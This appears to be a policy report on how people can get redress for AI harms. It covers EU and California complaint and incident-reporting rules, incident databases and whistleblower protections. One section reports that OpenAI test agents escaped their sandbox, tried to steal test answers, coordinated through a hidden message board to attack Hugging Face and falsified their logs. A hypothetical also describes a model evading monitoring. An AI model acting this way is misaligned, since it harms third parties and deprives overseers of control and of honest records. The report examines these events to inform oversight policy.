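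The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* claims that every country complied and that the EU published a list of around 2,000 authorities. The first claim conflicts with both the tracker and the Commission's list of contacts. CMS may be counting existing product-safety and sector regulators that have some role under the Act. A list of 2,000 authorities is little help to complainants unless someone tells them which one to use.

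On 6 August 2026, four days after the transparency rules took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not decided which authorities would supervise them. The previous government's bill had lapsed because of the general election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

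Busse's example is slightly too broad, because Danes could already use the AI Office tool. If the software that made the deepfake belonged to one of the two groups the AI Office supervises, a Dane could complain through it that the software's provider had failed to mark the output. The duty to mark output has also applied to older software since 2 December 2026. But a complaint about the person or company that published the deepfake would generally still need a Danish authority.

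Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry told B.T. that companies could not postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to get guidance from an authority. Without one, companies are left unsure how to follow the rules, and the public cannot report violations.

### Does the design work?

The Commission has a reasonable case for requiring names. It says on its website that it needs identification to assess and handle complaints properly. Investigators may need to ask for a missing screenshot or check whether two complaints concern the same event. Requiring names may also discourage companies from inventing complaints about rivals.

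A regulator does not need a name to follow up on a report, though. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where anonymous insiders can answer questions and follow the progress of their reports. PPC Land found that the complaint tool also offers a secure inbox. The Commission could therefore follow up with members of the public without asking who they are, at least when the report does not depend on their personal relationship to the harm.

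PPC Land reports a second reason for requiring identification, which is to let the AI Office assess the complainant's standing. This is hard to reconcile with Article 85, which requires only grounds for a complaint. A bystander who sees the requirement might assume that only victims can complain.

Giving a name is riskier for some complainants than for others. The mother probably has little to fear from OpenAI, but a freelance developer who relies on its model has more reason to worry. Complaints are confidential, but only within limits when the accused company has a right to see the evidence. For AI systems, Article 75d provides for negotiated access to the AI Office's file, subject to other people's legitimate interests, and the Commission has drafted detailed rules for this access. In its November 2026 *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*,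 the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft's safeguards on access to the file but asked for stronger protection for third parties who provide information.

The second argument for the design is expertise. A financial regulator understands lending, and the AI Office is better placed than most national bodies to examine a large model. This is a good reason to divide investigations between regulators, but not to make complainants choose the right one. Complainants know what happened to them, but the division depends largely on who developed the underlying model. New York's agencies had a simpler split, and most of the state's test callers still ended up in the wrong place.

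Referral should solve this problem, and the AI Office's willingness to pass complaints on is the best feature of the current system. But how well referral works depends on the authority that receives the complaint. If a Dane's complaint belongs with a national authority, the AI Office can hardly refer it to one that Denmark has not chosen. The Commission also says only that it "may" refer a complaint, where appropriate, and sets no time limit.

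Nobody has published the evidence needed to judge how often these problems occur. The Commission's pages on the complaint tool and the downstream channel give no complaint counts. National authorities report to the Commission every year, and the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches by the systems it supervises, but these reports and decisions would not necessarily cover complaints that led to no action. The most useful figures would be how many complaints each route received, how many were out of scope and how many of those reached another authority. A high share of out-of-scope complaints would suggest that the public cannot understand Article 75(1), but a low share would be harder to interpret because people who could not understand it may have given up before filing.

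### The United Kingdom's many regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI law or dedicated AI regulator, so a complainant must work out which existing law covers the harm. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some kinds of AI harm, but no single body coordinates them, and the committee concludes that some people will have no redress. It also notes that people often do not know that AI is affecting them.

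The committee took evidence from regulators, companies and campaigners, and received over 70 written submissions. It did not measure how many people had tried to complain and failed. It wants an AI bill and a new regulator, which could make it clearer where to start. The EU already has an AI law and an AI Office, but the rejected applicant may still do better with a data protection complaint, and the user with concerns about a model has no form to fill in. A new British regulator would help complainants more if it had to accept any complaint about AI and find the right investigator itself.

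## Incident databases and mandatory company reports

People whom regulators will not help can still try to put the harm on the public record, for example in the AI Incident Database (AIID). EU and California law also requires certain companies to report the worst incidents themselves, which should in principle spare victims the effort. But the databases depend heavily on news coverage, and the reporting requirements cover few of the harms people encounter in daily life.

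### How an event gets into a database

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out how an event enters the AIID:

1. Somebody submits a "report", which here means a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice.
2. An editor checks whether the database already covers the event. A second article about the same event joins the existing entry.
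3. The editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether the source identifies an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether the event caused harm or nearly did, and whether the evidence is adequate. The test of causation is whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI.
4. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and records who developed the system, who used it and whom it harmed.

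The editors do not investigate whether an allegation is true, and their titles use words such as "reportedly" where the facts remain in dispute.

Few of the people who submit reports seem to be victims. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of these, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors came across an article about an incident and passed it on. An unknown number of people sent the other 934 submissions anonymously, and some of them may be victims.

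The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection that relies on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the collection uses data from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The collection held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted them.

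The OECD monitor holds over six times as many incidents as the AIID, but part of the difference is duplication. The monitor's software processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story a week later may be counted as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

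Reliance on news also causes delays. On 14 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI note-taking tool had added a false claim of illegal drug use to the medical record of a patient, Rebecca Green. The AIID added the story five weeks later, according to its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. Four of the five newest entries on that page concerned people whom police or prosecutors had already pursued. One was a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to track his wife. A local television station covered his arrest in 2022, but the AIID did not add the case until September 2026.

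### The submission form as a victim meets it

The AIID's form is short and allows anonymous submissions, but it begins by asking for the web address of the report. If Green had gone to the AIID before any journalist had heard of her, she would have had a medical record but no public web page to submit.

Green could have created a source by describing the error on social media, but she would have had to disclose publicly that her medical record called her a drug user. Atherton and McGregor rank a first-hand post last among acceptable sources, after official documents, independent journalism and specialist or local reporting. They would accept one if it were the only direct evidence and somebody could preserve or corroborate it.

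The remaining fields are easier, though filling them in requires some knowledge of how the database works. She would have to give the post's title, author, date and text, choose between an "incident" and an "issue", and check whether the AIID already had an entry for the event. An editor could correct mistakes in any of these.

Another form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, appears to belong to the AIAAIC Repository. It requires links to "high quality, trusted" coverage, research, investigations or audits, so a patient's own post would probably not qualify.

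The rejected job applicant in New York would do worse than Green. She could post about her rejection, but she could not show that an AI system had caused it. Even a study showing that a hiring tool favours men might not count as an incident, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors to classify a statistical disparity as an issue if the source identifies no actual events.

Submitting an incident to a news-based database therefore takes little work, because somebody else has already documented it publicly. But the victim must first interest a journalist, a lawyer or a large online audience. A journalist needs a good story and usually a person willing to appear in it. A lawyer needs a claim worth the cost of pursuing. An online audience may turn on the person who posts. The mother whose son was encouraged by a chatbot to hurt himself might interest any of the three, and a lawsuit would give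 her a court filing, which the AIID ranks among the best sources. Somebody who lost a few hundred dollars because of a faulty automated decision probably couldn't interest any of them.

The AIID cannot demand records from a hospital or an employer, so readers can check an entry only if it has a public source. Requiring one also protects companies from invented accusations. The requirement is justified for a public archive by Sunstein's test of whether friction is proportionate to its purpose. The AIID is not a complaints service, where the same requirement would be sludge.

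The requirement also limits how well editors can protect victims. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out a harmed person's name if it adds nothing to the entry, but the linked article may already have published it.

### Which harms are over- and under-represented

Mengesha and colleagues rank AI incidents by how likely they are to reach a public database. The high class includes a chatbot's viral output and a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. The moderate class includes terrorism-related incidents that a government keeps quiet for national security reasons, and bias cases that go to court. The low class includes slow or diffuse harms, like that of the credit-scoring model, especially if the victims are marginalised or live in places that few reporters cover.

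Atherton and McGregor also warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events are likely to be over-represented, and that harms inside private organisations or routine administration may be missing.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. In 447 of them, or a third, the main harm to the child was sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often through fake images. Addiction or compulsive use was the main harm in only 79.

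Jiao and colleagues caution that these figures reflect what gets reported, and do not show that fake images harm more children than chatbot dependence does. A school or the police can act on a fake nude photograph, whereas dependence grows in private over months and may never produce a specific event that a newspaper would report.

None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Each reached the databases through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. In some cases the child had not used the AI product involved. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so a report button inside it would not have helped them.

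The study cannot show how many children tried to report and failed, because it covers only events someone had already made public. Jiao and colleagues did not record the country of each incident or how it came to light. They infer that cases from less-covered regions are missing because the three databases rely mainly on English-language sources.

Friction explains only some of these gaps. Nobody has measured the causes separately, so the table gives the most likely main cause of each gap, based on how the databases work.

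| What is missing | Main cause | Would an easier form help? |
|---|---|---|
| Harms with good evidence but no public source | Friction, from the source requirement | Yes, if editors could also check private evidence |
| Children's own accounts | Friction, because a child usually needs an adult to publish anything | Partly; it would also need safeguards for privacy |
| Slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot | Newsworthiness, and rules that require a specific event | Not without a change to those rules |
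| Harms in countries that the English-language press seldom covers | Language and the choice of sources | A little; searching local media would do more |
| Unfair decisions that victims cannot trace to AI | Detection | No |
| Failures inside companies | Secrecy and fear of liability | No |

Even with a perfect form, the AIID would therefore miss much of the harm. Mandatory reporting by companies should fix the problem in the last row of the table.

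### What obliges a company to report

According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents specifically as of May 2026, and New York's would not apply until 2027. Sidhu and colleagues show that the EU and California define a reportable event very differently.

| | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
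|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model against its own developer |
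| Deadline | For high-risk systems, 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | National authorities for high-risk systems; the AI Office for general-purpose models | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES); for imminent risks, an appropriate authority |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to a billion dollars in damage.

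The EU's list is closer to what ordinary people would call harm. The definition covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so if a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide, its provider might have to report the death. A biased hiring tool might breach fundamental rights, and its provider would have to report the breach once the high-risk rules apply.

Neither event would normally count in California. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is one that would kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot giving a teenager terrible advice is also not clearly a case of losing control of the system.

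California's law is broader than the EU's in one respect, since it can require a company to report that a model deceived it even if nobody has been harmed.

Neither system adds much to the public record. The EU does not require its authorities to publish or combine the reports. Mengesha and colleagues also think its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

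### California's route for the public

SB 53 also requires OES to set up a mechanism that a developer "or a member of the public" can use to report a critical safety incident, according to the bill's text as reproduced by the law firm Sidley.

Members of the public would rarely have a qualifying incident to report, because outsiders can seldom see that someone has stolen a copy of a model or that a model has deceived its developer. Employees are best placed to notice such incidents, and SB 53 has separate protections for them. A parent with a disturbing chatbot conversation has plenty of evidence, but the conversation is not a qualifying event.

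The route is also hard to find. Cal OES describes it on a page titled *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a unit name that would mean little to someone worried about a chatbot.

The statute, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), OES can share reports from companies and their employees with the governor and legislators, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. Confidentiality may reassure people who are nervous about reporting, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the state did with the reports.

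From 2027, OES must produce a report on the incidents that the public and large developers have reported to it. This may show whether anyone outside the industry uses the reporting channel.

### OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and tried to steal the answers to OpenAI's cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board where they could leave each other notes, and 700 joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of their activity logs.

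KQED reports that the victim, Hugging Face, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face had the technical skill to stop the attack but may not have known whose AI was behind it, and ordinary victims would probably find that even harder to work out.

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, an OES official said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Two of the law's four triggers, for a stolen model and for loss of control, require a death or injury. None was reported, so neither trigger applied, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. Another trigger requires catastrophic harm, and the damage was far less severe than that.

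That leaves deception, and the falsified logs look relevant. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about both conditions. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, as KQED points out, but not to leave the test or break into another company. The official's answer is defensible under the law's wording, which suggests that the wording is too narrow for this kind of event.

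OpenAI notified the EU, but that alone does not show that the breach met the EU's definition of a serious incident, since a company may report as a precaution.

Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI and outside investigators it chose to admit. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in the claim, but requiring OpenAI to admit auditors would at least have left less to its discretion.

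### Is burden the reason companies stay silent?

California had no mandatory report of the Hugging Face breach because the law did not require one. Paperwork was not the reason, since OpenAI had already investigated the breach and published an account of it, and a report to the state would have taken little extra work.

For events that do meet a threshold, a simple model helps to compare burden with incentives. Ignoring any benefit a company gets from being open, it reports when

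$$qF > c + L$$

If a company reports an incident, it bears the cost of preparing the report and may lose more if others use the report against it. If it hides the incident, it risks a penalty if the regulator finds out. If the report costs $20,000 to prepare and the company expects to lose $2 million from its use by others, abolishing the paperwork would reduce the total cost of reporting by only about 1%. When an incident falls below the reporting threshold, there is no penalty for hiding it, so the company has no legal reason to report it, however easy the form is.

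There is some evidence that $L$ matters. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, the AIID's founder, argues that companies avoid keeping written records of AI harm because people who sue them could obtain those records. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints without calling them incidents. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their incident data, but concedes that after eight years they largely have not. McGregor draws on long experience with companies but does not measure how often fear of lawsuits stops a report.

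Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported the specific incident in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

The filings did mention the general type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that harmed society broadly, for example through disinformation. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet had warned in advance of the relevant type of risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms, and Microsoft had done so for 60% and none.

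The gap is very hard to attribute to burden, because each of these companies was already writing a section on risks and adding a paragraph would have taken almost no extra work. The gap could be due to the rule's threshold as much as to unwillingness, since companies only have to disclose what matters to investors. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Burden may matter more for smaller organisations. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission incident report template that has fields for a product's EU database number, its serial or batch number and its software versions. A clinic that uses an AI note-taking tool might struggle to find these. It could, however, give just a likely cause in its first report and leave the full analysis until later. No study has tested whether requests for such details deter small firms from reporting.

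For the largest developers, though, the evidence points to thresholds and incentives. A shorter form would do little to change what they report.

### Proposals to widen reporting

Lowering the reporting threshold is the most direct remedy. Sidhu and colleagues cite some researchers who want companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and it could reveal harms that look trivial one at a time. It would also bring back the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports.

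McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials and companies already have experience sharing information about software flaws. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wide range of AI incidents and hazards and set out a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is politically sensible and would suit a case like Hugging Face, but it would not help Rebecca Green, whose medical record was wrong even though no one had attacked the system.

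McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might make products safer, but it would give the public no new information.

Jiao and colleagues want mandatory reports to record the child's age group, whether the child used the system and whether the system depicted the child. They suggest adding these fields to existing EU or OECD schemes rather than creating a new duty. Recording whether the child used the system would fill a gap, because the Commission's template covers harm to users, and the girls in Almendralejo were not users.

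Reporting duties that apply only to the biggest developers will miss many incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, three-quarters involved no company registered with the SEC, although unregistered companies include large private firms as well as small ones. Other researchers therefore propose that governments also support voluntary reports from victims, journalists, researchers and watchdogs. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to do this, such as how someone without technical knowledge could describe what went wrong. Voluntary reporting would help most if it accepted victims' own evidence without requiring them to get it published first.

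## Whistleblowing from inside AI companies

Unlike a rejected job applicant, an engineer who helped build a hiring tool already knows how it works, and could probably take an hour to write down what is wrong with it. If she keeps quiet, it is more likely because she fears for her job, her shares or her reputation in a small industry. For her, psychological costs and legal risk usually outweigh the effort of filling in a form.

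*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from other industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers since 1970. At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. More than 40% worried about retaliation, and between 57% and 67% suffered it (the range reflects gaps in the records). Only 13% reported anonymously, which is probably an underestimate, since anonymous whistleblowers are less newsworthy. Because the lists contain people whose reports succeeded and became famous, the figures cannot be used to estimate an ordinary engineer's risk of retaliation.

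In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If an engineer with the same stake saw a 1% chance of losing all of it by filing a report, her expected loss would be about $20,000. An hour spent on the form would cost her perhaps $200, so cutting it to ten minutes would hardly affect her decision.

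### One engineer's decision

Suppose an employee works for a large AI developer in San Francisco. Tests show that a new model can sometimes evade the company's monitoring, and her manager wants to release it on schedule anyway.

An employee has to work out whether the law covers her concern. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 created new duties that a company can breach, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. These include large developers' duties to follow their own published safety frameworks and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. If her employer fails to carry out monitoring that its framework promised, any employee may report that.

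If the company has broken no law, the engineer must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide. She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident and meet the law's threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. The engineer would find it very hard to calculate how many people the monitoring failure might kill, even though she can describe how it happened.

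An employee who decides to report a concern has to choose whom to tell. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who go to a manager with authority over them, a covered colleague who can investigate, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect employees who go public, and its list of recipients does not include independent safety researchers.

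An AI company employee's contract probably forbids her to disclose company information. California bars employers from adopting policies that prevent whistleblowing, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), so the contract should not stop an employee there from reporting a breach to a government agency. But she may not know that, or may not want to test it in court. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that such agreements may make staff censor themselves even with outside compliance reviewers, and recommends that managers explain exactly what the agreements allow.

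The details in an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. If a report describes test results that only eight people saw, the company can narrow the source to those eight. LawAI expects companies to be able to identify many internal whistleblowers, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. The Attorney General's channel has no anonymity or confidentiality requirement, although CalMatters notes that SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

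Finally, an engineer who turns out to be wrong is still protected if her mistake was reasonable. However, the internal channel that SB 53 requires accepts any report made in good faith, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An engineer with an honest hunch and thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

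A whistleblower who has a claim can seek damages and a court order, and the law shifts the burden of proof in her favour. The state can fine her employer only $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, but she might have to bring it after losing her job.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three told NPR that the company's stated reasons were pretexts (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

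Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. According to Koch et al. (2026), in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

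OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Even if its account is right, a colleague considering talking to an outside evaluator now knows that three people lost their jobs after doing so, but not precisely which exchanges broke the rules. The researchers said they feared a chilling effect, though nobody has measured whether there is one.

Constantin also describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, the letter says that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees knew what was wrong and told the people who could fix it, but their warning failed because those people had a deadline to meet.

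### The EU's whistleblower tool

Employees who distrust their managers can go to a regulator instead. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for AI insiders. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. Users must have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems. The tool has an anonymous inbox, and users can attach documents and write in any official EU language.

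Three staff members receive reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, thinks well of the channel, but it advised on the channel's policies and says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

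For its first eight months, the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool protected users mainly through confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not protect people from retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act. Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) notes that some could already rely on EU whistleblower law if their report also concerned a subject such as product safety or privacy.

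On 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover reports of AI Act breaches. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and pointed to a breach, but she does not need proof.

The tool is open to a wider range of reports than this protection covers. AIWI quotes the Commission as also welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer who reports a danger that no EU rule forbids may get a hearing from the AI Office but no protection against retaliation by her employer. California's internal channel also accepts some reports that the law does not protect.

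| | EU whistleblower tool | SB 53 internal channel | California's Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | People with a professional connection to a provider within the AI Office's remit | Covered employees of large frontier developers; probably any employee for breaches of law | Covered employees for catastrophic risks; any employee for breaches of law |
| Anonymity | Yes, with a two-way inbox | Yes, but the employer may guess | Not required by SB 53 |
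| Response | Receipt within 7 working days; word on whether the AI Office is competent within 14; feedback in three months, or six in exceptional cases | Monthly updates to the reporter; quarterly reports to the board | Hotline staff refer calls to the appropriate authority |
| Protection from retaliation | Whistleblower Directive, for contracts under EU law | California Labor Code, for contracts under California law | California Labor Code, for contracts under California law |

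California's monthly updates address the belief that nothing will happen after a report, at least if they contain more than a standard phrase. The EU tool's advantage is that the employer does not run it. The San Francisco engineer could use it too, though the Directive would not protect her. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that some American insiders might prefer the EU tool if they had no expert channel at home, but it also reports that California's Attorney General is hiring an AI specialist.

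The Commission has not published how many people have used the AI Act tool. The nearest comparison is its whistleblower tool for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates a handful of very large technology companies. That tool opened on 30 April 2024 and received 20 submissions by the end of the year, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). The two tools cover different companies and different wrongdoing, so this figure can't predict the count for the AI Act tool, but it does suggest that a low count would not be unusual.

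### The proposed federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that existing protections are generally stronger in the public sector. However, private companies build most of the largest models.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the Judiciary Committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section.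 All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026.

Grassley's bill would help the San Francisco engineer most by broadening what she may report. It would protect her if she disclosed a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and she would not have to show a breach of law or 50 potential victims. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

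### What companies publish and what their staff know

An employee who wants to report internally needs to know how her company's system works, preferably before she has anything to report. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on how open they are about this: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In the version online in June 2026, all six acknowledged having a policy, but only OpenAI had published one. Anthropic had said it planned to share more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

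Published policies can still have weaknesses. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI's policy for lacking detail on protections and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company. AIWI found that none of the six companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them. In contrast, AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published whistleblowing statistics.

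There is little evidence on what AI staff think of these systems. AIWI reports that "a large share" of the current and former employees and contractors it interviewed did not know of or understand their company's system. It does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People willing to talk to a whistleblower charity may well be more worried than their colleagues, so the finding cannot be used to estimate the percentage of all AI staff who are unaware of or confused by their company's system.

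The interviews and an anonymous survey better show how fear might discourage reporting. One respondent did not know the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. At a company like that, even finding out how to report carries a risk. Publishing the policy on a public website would let people read it unobserved.

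A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, may provide better numbers. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about their concerns, the channels they know about and the barriers to using them. AIWI checks respondents by tracking how they were recruited and asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. The survey page gives no sample size or results.

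The page also shows how hard it is to reassure this audience. On it, AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but the FAQ says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation (AIWI might distinguish timing data from identifying data, for example), but a security engineer deciding whether to take part would still notice the inconsistency.

### Contractors, staff abroad and outsiders

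SB 53 does not protect contractors. An earlier version of the bill did, but a California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments. This matters because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses or to run safety evaluations. LawAI thinks some contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees. The federal defence-bill amendment would explicitly cover contractors.

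Data workers, who label training material and review a model's answers, often work for a supplier. They may see disturbing outputs long before the public does. The EU tool accepts reports from suppliers and contractors, so a data worker in Nairobi could probably use it, but she would have no EU protection if her contract were under Kenyan law. SB 53 would not protect her either. She is also outside the group AIWI is surveying, so the new results will not show whether workers like her know about the EU tool.

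Location can exclude well-paid staff as well. An engineer in London who works for a Californian company may have a contract governed by neither California nor EU law, and would have to rely on British protections.

Outsiders who hold evidence but have no professional connection to the company have the fewest options. A researcher might receive leaked test results, or an engineer's husband might see messages about a concealed failure. Unlike SB 53, the Directive can protect a whistleblower's family members from retaliation, but this does not make the husband eligible to report through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Both he and the researcher can use the Office's complaint tool, but not anonymously or for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* for the Digital Markets Act has broader wording, inviting reports from "individuals with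 inside information", which would seem to include them both.

### Is narrow eligibility justified?

The best argument for limiting who may report is that it would improve the quality of reports. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for safety incidents are likely best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. An office with three people reading reports could not handle every minor complaint about a chatbot. Companies also have legitimate secrets, including details that could help someone misuse a model, and wider protection would let more people disclose them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that some safety groups share the worry that requiring too much transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage.

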